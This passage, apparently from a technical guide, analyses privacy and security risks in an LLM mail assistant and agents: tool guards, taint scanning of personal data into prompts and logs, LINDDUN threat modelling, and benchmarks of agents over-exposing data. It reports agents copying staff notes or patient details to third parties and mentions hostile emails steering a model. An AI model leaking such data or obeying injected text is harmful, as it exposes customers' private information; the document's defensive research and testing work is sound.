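- **What makes it possible:** the model can choose the customer or the recipient.
- **Who could cause it:** anyone whose text enters the prompt, or the model by mistake.
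- **Guard:** the program sets both the customer and the recipient from the verified sender's identity.
- **Test:** request another customer's record, then request that the reply go to another address. The program should refuse both, whatever the model writes.

With this guard, `look_up_customer` no longer accepts a customer number from the model, and `send_email` accepts only the text of the message. The order in which the model calls them then doesn't affect who receives the record. The guard does not stop the email from including more of the record than the customer needed.

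The guard is harder to design if the assistant must also write to other people, such as couriers. Wu and colleagues recommend labelling each value with its origin and the tool that produced it, and checking those labels before a dangerous call. This works well until the model rewrites several values into one message. After any customer lookup, a cautious program would treat the whole message as private and ask an employee to approve emails to anyone except that customer.

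The team should review these entries whenever it adds a tool or connects another server. For example, a new calendar tool that can invite outside guests also sends data out, so it forms a second dangerous pair with `look_up_customer` even if the code of both existing tools stays the same.

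## Tracing sensitive data into prompts, logs and model providers

A data-usage violation can happen without an attacker. When the mail assistant sends the model provider a customer's full record to answer a question about a parcel, a security scan reports nothing, because no untrusted text reached a dangerous operation.

A privacy scan can use the same taint analysis to trace a sensitive field, such as a date of birth (the source), to a place where new readers can see it or where it is kept longer (the sink). The sink can be a prompt, a log, an outside provider, or an embedding store, which holds texts as lists of numbers so that a program can search them by meaning.

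To decide whether sensitive data in a prompt is a violation, a scanner needs a rule that specifies who may receive which data, for what purpose and in what amount. User input that reaches a database command unchecked is a fault in almost any program. But a home address in a prompt may be fine when the model is answering a question about a parcel, and a violation when it is writing an advertisement, even if the code is nearly identical.

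The violation happens as soon as the program sends the prompt, so the scanner doesn't have to predict the model's reply. The facts it lacks are in contracts, account settings and privacy notices.

In Europe, the main legal basis for such rules is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of the principles behind it. Data minimisation means collecting only the data needed for a specific purpose, and purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose for which the company collected it. The GDPR's version of purpose limitation is slightly looser, since it also allows uses compatible with the original purpose.

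Companies must also tell people who their data will go to. The GDPR accepts "categories of recipients", but *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of mental health apps, cites official guidelines under which companies should generally name each recipient.

### Finding privacy threats with LINDDUN

LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE from the Belgian university KU Leuven, helps analysts find the flows that need a rule. Its name comes from seven types of threat:

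- Linking is connecting pieces of data about a person. The provider could connect a customer's emails over several months.
- Identifying is learning who somebody is. The signature in an email reveals the name behind a customer number.
- Non-repudiation is leaving people unable to deny something. The log preserves an angry email that its sender regrets.
- Detecting is working out that data about a person exists without reading it. An automatic reply reveals that an address belongs to a customer.
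- Data disclosure is collecting, storing or sharing more personal data than necessary.
- Unawareness and unintervenability mean that people don't know what happens to their data or can't influence it.
- Non-compliance is breaking the law, a standard or the company's own policy.

Non-repudiation, a threat in LINDDUN, is the reverse of STRIDE's repudiation threat. A detailed log is STRIDE's remedy for a customer who denies having cancelled an order, but under LINDDUN the log itself can be the problem. The company has to decide which disputes it needs evidence for and keep only that evidence.

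Sion, Wuyts and colleagues, in *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, propose going through the diagram one flow at a time and looking for threats at the sender, on the way and at the receiver. The mail assistant has 14 elements but only eight flows, so the analyst makes fewer passes, though each takes longer. For flows 2, 3 and 6, the analysis might find these threats:

| Flow | At the sender | On the way | At the receiver |
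|---|---|---|---|
| 2: database to prompt builder | The database returns the whole record when the task needs one order | Someone reads an unencrypted connection | The prompt builder uses payment data for a purpose the customer never heard of |
| 3: prompt builder to provider | The program includes details that identify the customer | An observer learns when the company handles mail | The provider builds a profile from many prompts |
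| 6: both processes to log | The program writes payment details that don't belong there | Someone reads an unencrypted connection | The log keeps the details for years |

Most of these threats involve no attacker. Sion and colleagues point out that the person at risk doesn't have to take part in the flow, and that every component in it can contribute to the harm while working as designed. Encryption therefore does little for flow 3 here, although it addresses most of that flow's threats under STRIDE.

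Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) extended LINDDUN to generative AI in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*. They found 127 threats in a human-resources chatbot, added what they learned to the framework, and then found 98 threats in a multi-agent AI assistant. Only nine of the 98 depended on the new AI-specific categories. One of these categories, fabrication, would cover a case where a model invents a missed payment and a program stores it as fact.

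This suggests that a team can do most of the analysis with ordinary LINDDUN. But the analysts were from the university that developed LINDDUN, and nobody analysed the same assistant independently, so the study can't show what they overlooked. *PriMod4AI* (2026) argues that methods based on LINDDUN miss attacks on the model, such as extracting its training data. These attacks matter less to the mail assistant's company, which doesn't train models.

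Scanners automate only part of this analysis. *The Good, the Bad, and the (Un)Usable* (2024), a review of tools that build privacy checks into software development, found that code analysers typically cover data disclosure and non-compliance. A scanner that checks each prompt separately won't warn that the provider could combine them into a profile.

### From the customer record to a rule

Before scanning, the team has to classify the fields in the customer record and decide who may receive each one. For a question about a delivery, the decisions might look like this:

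| Field | Provider may receive it to answer the question | Log may keep it to help find faults |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery date | Yes | No |
| First name | Yes | No |
| Home address | No | No |
| Payment history | No | No |
| Staff notes | No | No |

A scanner can suggest labels from names such as `date_of_birth`, but a person should check them. *Helping Code Reviewer Prioritize* (2023), which used static analysis to find personal data in open-source programs, reports that its tool flagged the address "noreply@test.org" as personal data. Missing real personal data is a worse mistake, and it is easy to make when a column has an uninformative name such as `notes` or `field_7`. The review of privacy tools found that users normally have to specify the sources and sinks themselves.

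The scanner then traces each field and compares the result with an allowlist for each recipient and purpose. In plain pseudocode:

```
ALLOW provider A, to answer a delivery question:
    order number, delivery date, first name
    at most one order
ALLOW prompt log, to find faults:
    order number
    at most one order

FOR each path from a labelled field to a prompt, log or outside service:
    find the recipient and the purpose
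    IF either is unknown:
        ask a reviewer
    ELSE IF no ALLOW rule covers this recipient and purpose:
        report the recipient
    ELSE IF the rule does not list the field:
        report the field
    ELSE IF the code can send more orders than the rule allows:
        report the amount
```

In flow 2, the program copies the whole record into the prompt, so the scanner reports the home address, the payment history and the staff notes. The developer could delete those three fields from the copy, but building the prompt from a list of named fields is safer, because if another team later adds a date of birth to the database, it won't go into every prompt automatically.

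The purpose is harder to determine, because the assistant uses one template for all emails and the code doesn't show what a customer will ask. The company could split the task in two, so that a model call reads only the email and chooses a category from a fixed list, and the program then fetches the fields allowed for that category. Each branch of the code would then have a purpose that a scanner can check.

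In this design, the model's behaviour can again expose the wrong fields, either because it picks the wrong category by mistake or because a hostile email steers its choice. The rule still limits what can be released to fields that at least one category allows.

**Flow 3.** The scanner needs to find out who receives the prompt. If the code sends it through a gateway that can forward it to provider A or provider B, the prompt should contain only fields that both may receive:

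allowed fields = allowed(A) ∩ allowed(B)

If the company permits first names for A but not for B, the program has to leave them out or always route to A. A shared wrapper such as `ask_model` causes a similar problem with purposes, since every feature calls it. Developers can solve this by making each feature pass its purpose to the wrapper, so the scanner can find it in the code.

**Flow 6.** Permission to send a field to the provider doesn't extend to the log, which has a different purpose and different readers. The current program writes the entire prompt and reply to the log, and the scanner reports every field except the order number. Logging the request number, time, template version and order number would usually be enough to find a fault. Error reports need the same check, because a program that crashes during a model call may send the whole prompt to an outside monitoring service.

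The model's reply is harder to handle because the scanner has to decide which labels carry over from the prompt. Keeping all of them is the cautious choice, and it means the program shouldn't log free-text replies by default. A category from a fixed list is safer to log, although some categories, such as "medical complaint", are themselves sensitive.

### What the code doesn't show

A program can send only approved fields to an approved provider and still break a company's promise to its customers, because the promise may depend on what the provider does with the data. According to OpenAI's data terms for developers, OpenAI doesn't train its models on API data unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes a similar default of deletion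 within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and enforcing its usage policy.

Small differences in code or settings can change these periods:

| Choice | Effect on stored data | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Responses interface, default settings | OpenAI also stores response data for at least 30 days so that the program can use it again | Code, but only to a reader who knows the default |
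| `store=true` in an account with zero data retention | OpenAI treats the value as false | Account settings, which override the code |
| One of Anthropic's "Covered Models" | Anthropic requires limited retention and review | The model's name is in the code or configuration, the consequence is in the terms |
| Anthropic's Files interface | Anthropic keeps each file until the customer deletes it, even under a zero-retention agreement | Code and terms |

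A scanner that relies on the `store` setting could therefore raise a false alarm when it reads `store=true`, or miss a real problem when the setting is absent. Changing only the model name can end a zero-retention arrangement. Anthropic attributes the retention requirement for Covered Models to its safety work. *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, dates the requirement to June 2026 and gives the retention period as 30 days. Anthropic also warns that several features can override zero-retention controls.

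The company can record these facts in the allowlist, for example by approving a provider only with a given model, interface and account setting. Someone then has to keep the entries up to date. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy dated between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months. Contracts with business customers may change less often, but each entry should still have a date and a person responsible for it.

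Consumer terms can be very different. King and colleagues examined the policies of six large American developers as of May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. An employee who pastes a customer's email into a personal chatbot account may put the email under such terms, and scanning the mail assistant's code will not reveal that this happened.

A scanner can check that the program reads a consent field, such as `ai_consent`, before it builds the prompt, but it cannot check whether the customer understood the question or agreed to this particular purpose.

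Free text is probably the hardest case. A customer may explain a missed delivery by mentioning a hospital stay, and that health information goes to the provider in flow 3 even though no database field is labelled as health data. Filters can remove card numbers because they have a fixed format, but a sentence about an illness can take any form. The company should therefore treat the body of every email as potentially sensitive, and choose a provider and settings that suit the most sensitive content likely to appear. Agents add a further difficulty because they can choose at run time to send data to recipients the developers didn't anticipate.

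### Comparing code, traffic and privacy policies

Georgiou and colleagues tested how well companies' disclosures match their software. In July and August 2026, they examined the code of 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching, recorded the apps' network traffic and analysed their privacy policies. Two language models extracted the claims from the policies. The models' labels differed from the researchers' in only 7 of 240 cases, so errors in reading the policies can't explain the main results.

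Fourteen of the 25 companies disclosed that outside AI providers process user data, but only five named a provider. The other nine used phrases such as "AI services". Four companies said they train models on user content, and seven of those that mentioned AI did not mention training. The researchers found 127 trackers (components that report on users' behaviour or on crashes) across the apps, but the policies named only 19 of them (15%).

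Three apps with an AI chatbot as their main feature, Talkie, Ash and Neurofit, had policies that didn't mention outside AI. This doesn't prove a violation, because a company can run a model on its own servers. The researchers typed a unique marker phrase into 12 apps, and in the five where they could read the traffic, the phrase went to the app's own servers. They couldn't tell whether those servers passed it to a model provider, because they could observe only the first place the phone sent data.

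It can be hard to identify from outside which company receives an app's data. The journaling app Rosebud lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq in its policy, but the app downloaded a list of models that included Google's Gemma. Georgiou and colleagues count this as a gap in the policy. However, Gemma's weights are public, so another company could run the model without sending anything to Google. A recipient rule therefore has to name the company that operates the model, which is not always the company that made it.

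The coaching app Rocky sent the text of every coaching message to Amazon's speech service to turn it into audio, but its policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. A scanner that looks only for language-model libraries would miss this transfer. The messages were also harder to label than a database field, because they were the app's replies and could reveal what the user had confided. MobSF, one of the scanners in the study, gave Rocky a joint-highest security score even though the app contained a permanent access key to Amazon's services.

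Comparing code with policies also produces false alarms. The researchers' process flagged 30 cases in which an app requested a permission, such as microphone access, that its policy did not seem to cover. They rejected seven after finding that the policy disclosed the permission indirectly. One of the remaining 23 was the clinical app Limbic, whose developers replied that they never use the microphone and that a customer-support component had added the permission automatically. Another developer, Hapday, updated its policy in response to name its AI providers.

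The mail assistant's company can look further than these researchers because it has access to its own server code. It can also put a marker in a test customer's payment history, email a question about a delivery, and search the outgoing prompt and the log for the marker. Finding the marker proves a leak, but its absence rules out a leak only on the route that the test email took.

### How well privacy scanners work

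HoundDog.ai sells a scanner that, according to The Hacker News (2025), tracks more than 100 types of sensitive data into prompts, logs, files and outside components. Those are the company's own claims, and the number of types doesn't measure how many real flows the scanner finds. For example, it could recognise a hundred kinds of field by name and still miss an illness described in a field called `notes`.

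No one appears to have published an independent measurement of how well any privacy scanner detects personal data entering prompts. In *SoK*, Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026) reviewed 290 papers on privacy policies and similar documents and found that checks of software against its policies still focus mainly on mobile apps. They list AI-centred systems as an open area for research.

The closest recent evidence also comes from phone apps. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) compared an AI agent with FlowDroid, an established taint analyser, on finding where data such as locations and passwords leaked to networks and logs. The agent often found more of the leaks involving complicated behaviour, such as data passing between app components, and did about as well on ordinary ones. The result is encouraging because prompts also usually leave a program over the network. But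 the test didn't require the agent to judge whether a recipient had permission to use the data for a particular purpose.

Microsoft has tried using language models to find a related privacy problem in its own code. In *Surfacing Hidden Privacy Risks in Code*, Aloraini and Haslam (2026) looked for default-grant access, where a program admits everyone a developer hasn't explicitly blocked. In the mail assistant, the page that displays the prompt log might block only temporary staff. If the company later creates an account type for outside contractors, those contractors can read the customers' emails in the log. Ordinary static analysis has trouble finding this flaw because each line looks reasonable, and the risk comes from defaults and the behaviour of the surrounding framework.

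The first version gave a model a fixed prompt and raised too many false alarms. The second also retrieved relevant examples from a collection based on known incidents. Across nine Microsoft repositories with more than 183,000 methods (small units of code), the second version found more than twice as many confirmed problems during reviews of code changes. The false-positive rate did not improve significantly. If that rate is the share of alarms that are wrong, reviewers also had to read roughly twice as many false alarms. Results were especially noisy in TypeScript and C++.

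A team can make this flaw easier to detect by denying access to the log page by default and allowing only a short list of roles. A scanner then has to confirm that the list exists and that the page enforces it, which is much simpler than judging whether a list of excluded roles is complete.

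## Checking whether an agent shares more data than the task needs

Suppose an employee tells the agent version of the mail assistant to ask a courier to redeliver a parcel. The assistant calls `look_up_customer`, which returns the customer's whole record, and then emails the courier with `send_email`. The email contains the customer's address, which the courier needs, but also a staff note about the customer's hospital stay. Both tools worked as their developers intended. The model, rather than any line of code, copied the note into the email, and it may leave the note out next time.

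Older software has a similar problem. *EDEFuzz A Web API Fuzzer for Excessive Data Exposures* (2024) notes that web services often send an app far more data than it needs, and that testers have trouble detecting this because nothing crashes. *Mockingbird* (2025) reports an average F1 improvement of 24.1% over the best earlier tool. In those services the code determines which fields are sent, but an agent's model can choose different fields each time.

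Ordinary tests of an agent are unlikely to reveal the problem either. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents without special privacy protection and found that 86–92% of leaks happened in steps where the agent completed its task. A test that only checks whether the courier received the request would pass even if the agent had shared too much data.

### Calculating the over-exposed data

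Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this failure data over-exposure: an agent sends a third party data that the user neither meant to share nor needed to share for the task. In their example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment, and the agent also sends the card number and security code. Their definition, with the sets renamed in plain words, is:

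over-exposed = (sent \ (required ∪ intended)) ∩ source

An agent overshares when it sends data from the source tool that the task did not require and the user did not intend to share.

Suppose the employee's request was: "Ask the courier to redeliver the parcel. Give them the order number and the date of the missed delivery." The customer's record has eight fields:

| Field | Sent to the courier | Intended | Required | Over-exposed |
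|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missed delivery date | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Name | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Home address | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Phone number | Yes | No | No | **Yes** |
| Staff notes | Yes | No | No | **Yes** |
| Date of birth | No | No | No | No |
| Payment history | No | No | No | No |

The assistant sent six fields through flow 5. Four were intended or required, so it over-exposed two. The company's opening hours don't count if the email also mentions them, because they didn't come from the record.

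It is debatable whether the courier needs the phone number. A courier might like to call ahead, but can redeliver the parcel without calling. Lin and colleagues count a field as required only if the task would fail without it. Under that rule, a company that allows sharing phone numbers with couriers would get a false alarm unless the employee's request mentioned the number.

The formula also covers less than the company's own rules about purposes and recipients. If the employee asks the assistant to send the courier the payment history, that field is intended and so not over-exposed, even if the employee has no right to share it. The definition depends on what the user wants, even though the data in the mail assistant is about someone else. It also covers only data that reaches a third party, so it excludes the copy in the company's log (flow 6). It excludes the prompt (flow 3) too if the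 model provider processes it solely on the user's behalf.

Checking fields one at a time can also miss what a recipient could work out. Staab and colleagues give the example of "medical hardship", a vague phrase that reveals more when an agent sends it to a hospital that can look up the person's clinical records.

### How AgentRaft tests an agent

AgentRaft runs the agent on requests written to make it use particular tools, then inspects what it sends:

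1. It builds a graph of the agent's tools. It links two functions if the output type of one fits the input type of the other, and a language model removes links that make no sense. In the mail assistant, `look_up_customer` can supply text to `send_email`, so AgentRaft would link them.
2. It lists every path without loops from a function that reads the user's data to one that sends data to a third party.
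3. It chooses which fields of a test record the user intends to share. A language model then writes a request for those fields that should lead the agent along the path. AgentRaft tries five requests per path.
4. It runs the agent and records what each tool receives and returns. A language model matches reworded data to the original fields.
5. Three language models, two of which also do some of the earlier steps, vote on whether the task would have failed without each extra field. AgentRaft reports the path if at least one run over-exposed data.

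Choosing the intended fields before writing the request is a good idea because nobody has to guess later what the user meant, and the committee only has to decide what the task required.

Lin and colleagues first tested four agents they had built, with 233 functions modelled on tools from a public MCP marketplace. AgentRaft flagged 319 of the 474 paths it tested, and human reviewers confirmed 295 of those, a precision of 92.48%.

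The AgentRaft paper reports no overall recall, because users can make too many different requests for anyone to list every affected path. Instead, it measures how quickly AgentRaft finds known cases in one of the four agents, an office assistant. With 150 prompts, AgentRaft found 75 of 76 affected paths (98.68%), while unguided prompts found fewer than 20% even with 300. This is strong evidence that guided prompts save effort. But AgentRaft itself had originally found all 76 paths, so the 98.68% doesn't measure how many it misses.

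The graph is one likely cause of misses, because AgentRaft tests only the paths the graph contains. The graph contained 90.69% of the links that human reviewers identified. If it missed links independently of one another, it would contain about 82% of paths with two links (0.9069²) and 75% of those with three.

### Five agents on one model

Lin and colleagues then ran the same tests on five existing agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes. AgentRaft found over-exposure in 759 of 2,337 tested paths (32.48%), counting a path separately for each agent. Claude Code over-exposed data least often (11.67% of runs) and Codex most often (33.60%).

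All five agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with simulated tools and generated data. This made it possible to compare the software around the model, but the results are not failure rates for the products people use. Claude Code, for example, ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of Claude.

The choice of model can greatly affect how often an agent leaks data. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents that work across personal apps such as calendars and messengers. Among agents that completed more than 75% of tasks, the share of attempted tasks with a leak ranged from 14% to 98%. Goel and Gurevych warn against treating these figures as real-world rates, because they selected scenarios likely to cause leaks. The same caution applies to AgentRaft's results, because its requests are designed to send data along risky paths.

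The 759 cases also include some false alarms, since people checked only representative examples by hand. If the 92.48% precision held here, about 702 cases would be real, or 30% of the paths. But precision usually falls when fewer of the tested paths are affected. In the first test, AgentRaft raised 24 false alarms on at most 179 unaffected paths. At that rate, and assuming it missed nothing, only about 515 of the 759 cases would be real, but over-exposure would still be common, at 22% of the paths.

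### Who decides what the task required?

Lin and colleagues compared the committee of three models with human labels on 263 fields from the office assistant. Individually, the models made 30, 32 and 38 mistakes, but their majority vote was wrong on only seven fields. If their mistakes were independent, the vote would be wrong on about 11, so the models don't seem to make many of the same mistakes on these fields.

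However, the human reviewers applied the same strict definition of "required" as the models, so their agreement doesn't show that a particular company would consider the same data required.

A company can avoid this by deciding in advance what each recipient may receive. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2,150 simulated business tasks, each with a table listing which private facts each tool may receive. When two people independently relabelled a sample, they agreed on 93% of the entries. For the mail assistant, the allowlist of fields, recipients and purposes could serve as such a table, with the courier added as a recipient.

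Over-exposure was still common under these fixed rules, so the problem doesn't depend on having a committee of models decide what was necessary. Hu and colleagues tested nine agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. More than 80% of the messages, descriptions and work notes the agents wrote contained at least one forbidden fact. In one medical case, GPT-5.5 handled the early steps largely correctly, then put the patient's symptom, insurance type and card digits into a summary for an administrative team.

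### Telling the model to share less

The easiest remedy is to add a privacy instruction to the prompt. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three older models on 20 everyday tasks, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Without a privacy instruction, 81–88% of the models' tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data. With an instruction and examples, the share fell to 36% for GPT-4o, 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76% for Llama-3.3-70B.

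Two studies with newer models differ on how much instructions help. Staab and colleagues found that a privacy instruction changed the share of steps without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked more with it. Goel and Gurevych tried three instructions that were more specific. These cut leaks from 51.7% of attempted tasks to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the models also completed more tasks.

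The wording of the instructions probably explains part of the difference. One of Goel and Gurevych's instructions made the model state, before writing anything, who the recipient was and what would be appropriate to tell them. Goel and Gurevych also gave the model all the relevant data at once for a single task, while Staab and colleagues' agents worked through about six tasks in a row and had to find the information themselves.

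A specific instruction is worth adding to the mail assistant because it costs almost nothing, but none of these instructions eliminated leaks.

### Rewriting the tool call before it leaves

ToolMinimize checks each tool call after the model writes it and before the tool receives it. In Li and Xu's example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer centre. ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", which is all the service needs. It has four ways to rewrite a call:

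- remove an optional field;
- replace a value with a more general one, such as a city for a street address;
- substitute a harmless value in the right format;
- shorten a value, for example by rounding coordinates.

To measure the effect, Li and Xu give each unnecessary item of sensitive data a cost:

cost = sensitivity × exposure

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data-processing agreement. Items the task needs score 0. The cancer centre's name scores 4, and its street address and postcode score 3 each, so the original call scores 10, compared with 0 for the rewritten call.

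Li and Xu tested three models on AgentPrivBench, their benchmark of 90 scenarios. Over the resulting 307 tool calls, ToolMinimize reduced measured data exposure by 81.2–92.0%, depending on the model, and typically took under two milliseconds per call. These reductions count only the data it detected. Its basic version recognised 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and let the rest through unchanged.

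The reported "100% task validity" means that every rewritten call had the right format and kept the information the benchmark listed as necessary, but the task could still fail. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map tasks in which ToolMinimize had removed an address the service needed. On 50 scenarios modelled on another benchmark, only 60% of the results were valid.

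ToolMinimize's basic version would leave the staff note in the email to the courier, because it treats the body as necessary to any useful email. An extended version detects sensitive items and asks GPT-4o whether the task needs each one. This removed all the detected unnecessary data from the 14 emails in the test, but added about 0.8 seconds per tool call. It also makes the result depend on a model's judgement again.

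Any component that rewrites messages to remove private data needs information about the task. Goel and Gurevych tested a separate model that removed private data from finished messages without access to the task. The share of scenarios with leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but task completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter also removed information the recipient needed.

PrivacyFlow, Staab and colleagues' method, works earlier, before the agent acts. It plans which data each recipient should get and considers what they could infer from it. This cut the number of steps with a leak by 53–80%. The average task score fell only from 0.970 to 0.942 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but from 0.902 to 0.716 with DeepSeek V3.2. PrivacyFlow can also ask the user when it is unsure, but with GPT-5.4 it did so in 89% of steps, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

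### What static analysis can still find

Lin and colleagues argue that techniques which model data flows from source code "would likely fail" to detect over-exposure, because the model decides at run time which tools to use and what to pass on. They are right that code can't show whether a particular email will contain the staff note. But it can show how much data the model has available to leak. It follows from their definition that:

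over-exposed ⊆ source \ (required ∪ intended)

However the model behaves, it can't over-expose a field that the source tool never returned, unless it has seen that field elsewhere, such as in an earlier lookup or in the customer's own email. In the courier example, `look_up_customer` returns eight fields and the task calls for four, so the assistant can over-expose at most four. If the tool returned only the order number, delivery date, name and address, the assistant couldn't over-expose anything from the record. A scanner can therefore look for tools that return whole records, for instance through a database query that selects every column.

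Static analysis can also check what a tool returns before the model sees it. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a taint analyser that treats an MCP tool's return values, error messages and logs as sinks. It flagged 1,317 of 10,655 servers (12.4%), including some that exposed passwords or access keys. This works well for data that no task should need. A home address is harder to judge, because a courier needs it but most other recipients don't.

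Free-text arguments that go to outside recipients are another warning sign. Hu and colleagues found that limiting a tool's other fields doesn't help much if the model can put the same data into a message. For emails to couriers, the company could use a fixed template and have the program fill in the four fields from the database. The model would choose only the type of request, such as "redeliver", and would have nowhere to put the staff note. Ordinary taint analysis could then check which fields reach the email.

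AgentRaft starts with a static comparison of the tools' input and output types, and Lin and colleagues suggest using the graph to check for risky paths before release. A scanner that raised an alarm for every path in their test of five existing agents would have agreed with AgentRaft about a third of the time. Its alarms would be too noisy to block a release, but good enough for deciding which paths to test at run time. In the mail assistant, those tests should focus on replies to customers, which are too varied for a fixed template.

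## Judging a scanner and testing what it misses

A scanner is worth using in the release process if it finds the faults that matter to the company without raising so many false alarms that developers ignore it. Published scores are a poor guide to both, so a company needs to test scanners on its own code. For example, Zhang and colleagues report 98.5% precision for Agent Audit on synthetic test files, yet the tool found no validated flaws in Langflow.

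### A test set with one fault per flow

A company's own past faults make the best test cases. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes how Airbnb collected such faults from outside researchers' bug reports, penetration tests and its own engineers. A confirmed fault must be in the code just before the fix and gone just after, so every fix supplies a vulnerable version and a fixed one.

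A new AI feature has few past faults, so the team has to plant some. For the mail assistant, it could start with one per flow:

| Flow | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: email to prompt | The sender's display name goes into the system prompt | The system prompt is fixed text | Untrusted text steers the model |
| 2: record to prompt | The program copies the whole record | The program copies a list of permitted fields | Data use beyond its purpose |
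| 3: prompt to provider | The gateway may choose a provider that isn't approved for first names | The program always uses the approved provider | Data use beyond its purpose |
| 4: output to query | The program runs SQL that the model wrote | The program runs a fixed query limited to the verified customer | Too much trust in output |
| 5: output to email | The model chooses the recipient | The program sets the recipient | Too much trust in output |
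| 6: prompt to log | The program logs the whole prompt | The program logs the request and order numbers | Data use beyond its purpose |

The scanner should pass a test only if it reports the right fault in the vulnerable version and doesn't report it in the fixed one. Otherwise, a scanner that flagged every database call would pass the test for flow 4.

Planting one fault in each flow shows whether the scanner recognises that kind of fault at all. Measuring recall takes more faults, perhaps ten variants per flow, with the fault hidden behind a wrapper, split across two files or reached through an alias. Even ten variants give only a rough estimate, since a scanner with a true recall of 80% would find all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Someone other than the person who tunes the scanner's rules should plant the faults and keep some of them secret.

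The team should calculate precision and recall separately for each type of failure, because overall figures can obscure large differences between types. Suppose a scanner finds 8 of 10 steering faults, 18 of 20 output faults and 4 of 30 data-use faults. Its overall recall is 50%, but its recall is 90% for output faults and about 13% for data-use faults.

If the scanner uses a model, each test needs several runs, and the team has to decide how to combine the results. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* kept only the data flows that most runs reported, which removed many one-off mistakes but also some real flows. For example, if a scanner finds a certain fault in 40% of runs, at least one of five independent runs will find it 92% of the time, but a majority of the five will find it only 32% of the time. A majority vote is therefore better suited to deciding whether to block a release,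 while an audit should cover everything that any run reported.

### Why a good rule can be wrong most of the time

A test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed versions makes precision look much better than it will be in practice, because real faults are rare. Suppose the company's code has 1,000 places where model output reaches a sensitive operation, and 10 of them are faulty. A rule catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless places.

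- It flags 0.90 × 10 = 9 real faults.
- It also flags 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50 harmless places.
- Its precision is 9 / (9 + 50), or about 15%.

On a test set of 100 vulnerable and 100 fixed versions, the same rule would raise 90 correct alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of 95%. In general,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is recall, b is the share of places that are faulty, and f is the share of harmless places that the rule flags. With these figures, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 17%, while cutting f from 5% to 1% would increase it to 48%.

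Whether 15% is good enough depends on how the team uses the rule. At ten minutes per alarm, checking all 59 takes about ten hours, or little more than an hour per real fault, which is reasonable for a yearly audit. If the team made the rule a condition for merging code, five out of six blocks would be false alarms, and developers would soon find ways around it.

### How general scanners do on agent software

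*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of CodeQL and Semgrep on agent software. The researchers, who are at the University at Buffalo and have no stake in either product, ran both tools on 217 published flaws in the OpenClaw agent. Semgrep Pro, the commercial version, detected 47 (21.7%), and CodeQL with its extended security queries detected 30 (13.8%). Together they detected 68 flaws, only nine of which were detected by both.

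Most of these are familiar weaknesses, such as missing permission checks, in software that runs an agent. The researchers also used a December 2025 version of CodeQL, which did not yet have a JavaScript query for system prompt injection. The results therefore show that general rules miss many faults in the code around a model, but they don't measure how well today's CodeQL finds untrusted text in a system prompt.

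The researchers then wrote ClawAudit, a set of 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries based on OpenClaw flaws published before April 2026. On the 217 later flaws, recall rose to 66.8% with Semgrep and 75.1% with CodeQL. This is strong evidence for writing rules that fit one's own codebase, though the scoring was lenient. A flaw counted as detected if the scanner raised any alarm in a file that the fix changed, even if the alarm was about something else.

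On the current OpenClaw code, the extended rule sets raised 3,473 alarms with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. The researchers checked 25 alarms from each tool and found three correct in each sample, a precision of 12%. Reading the Semgrep alarms alone would take about 580 hours at ten minutes each. All six correct alarms came from narrow rules, such as one for a sandbox that is off by default, while the rules that fired most often produced none of them. A team adopting such a rule set should turn on the narrow rules first.

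Pattern-based rules seem able to detect missing authorization checks in a codebase that writes those checks consistently, although *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that they cannot. OpenClaw's checks often go through named helper functions, so a rule can look for operations that lack the call. With ClawAudit's queries, CodeQL detected 15 of the 18 flaws labelled as missing authorization, up from none. It detected only half of the incomplete lists of forbidden inputs, which are much harder to find because a list with an entry missing looks just like a complete one.

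On the benchmark built for Agent Audit, the free Python scanner Bandit found 11 of the 42 flaws, one more than Semgrep. Bandit found none of the flaws in MCP configurations. Agent Audit's developers report Bandit's recall as 29.7%, but they counted only 37 flaws. Over all 42, its recall would be 26%.

### Language models as reviewers

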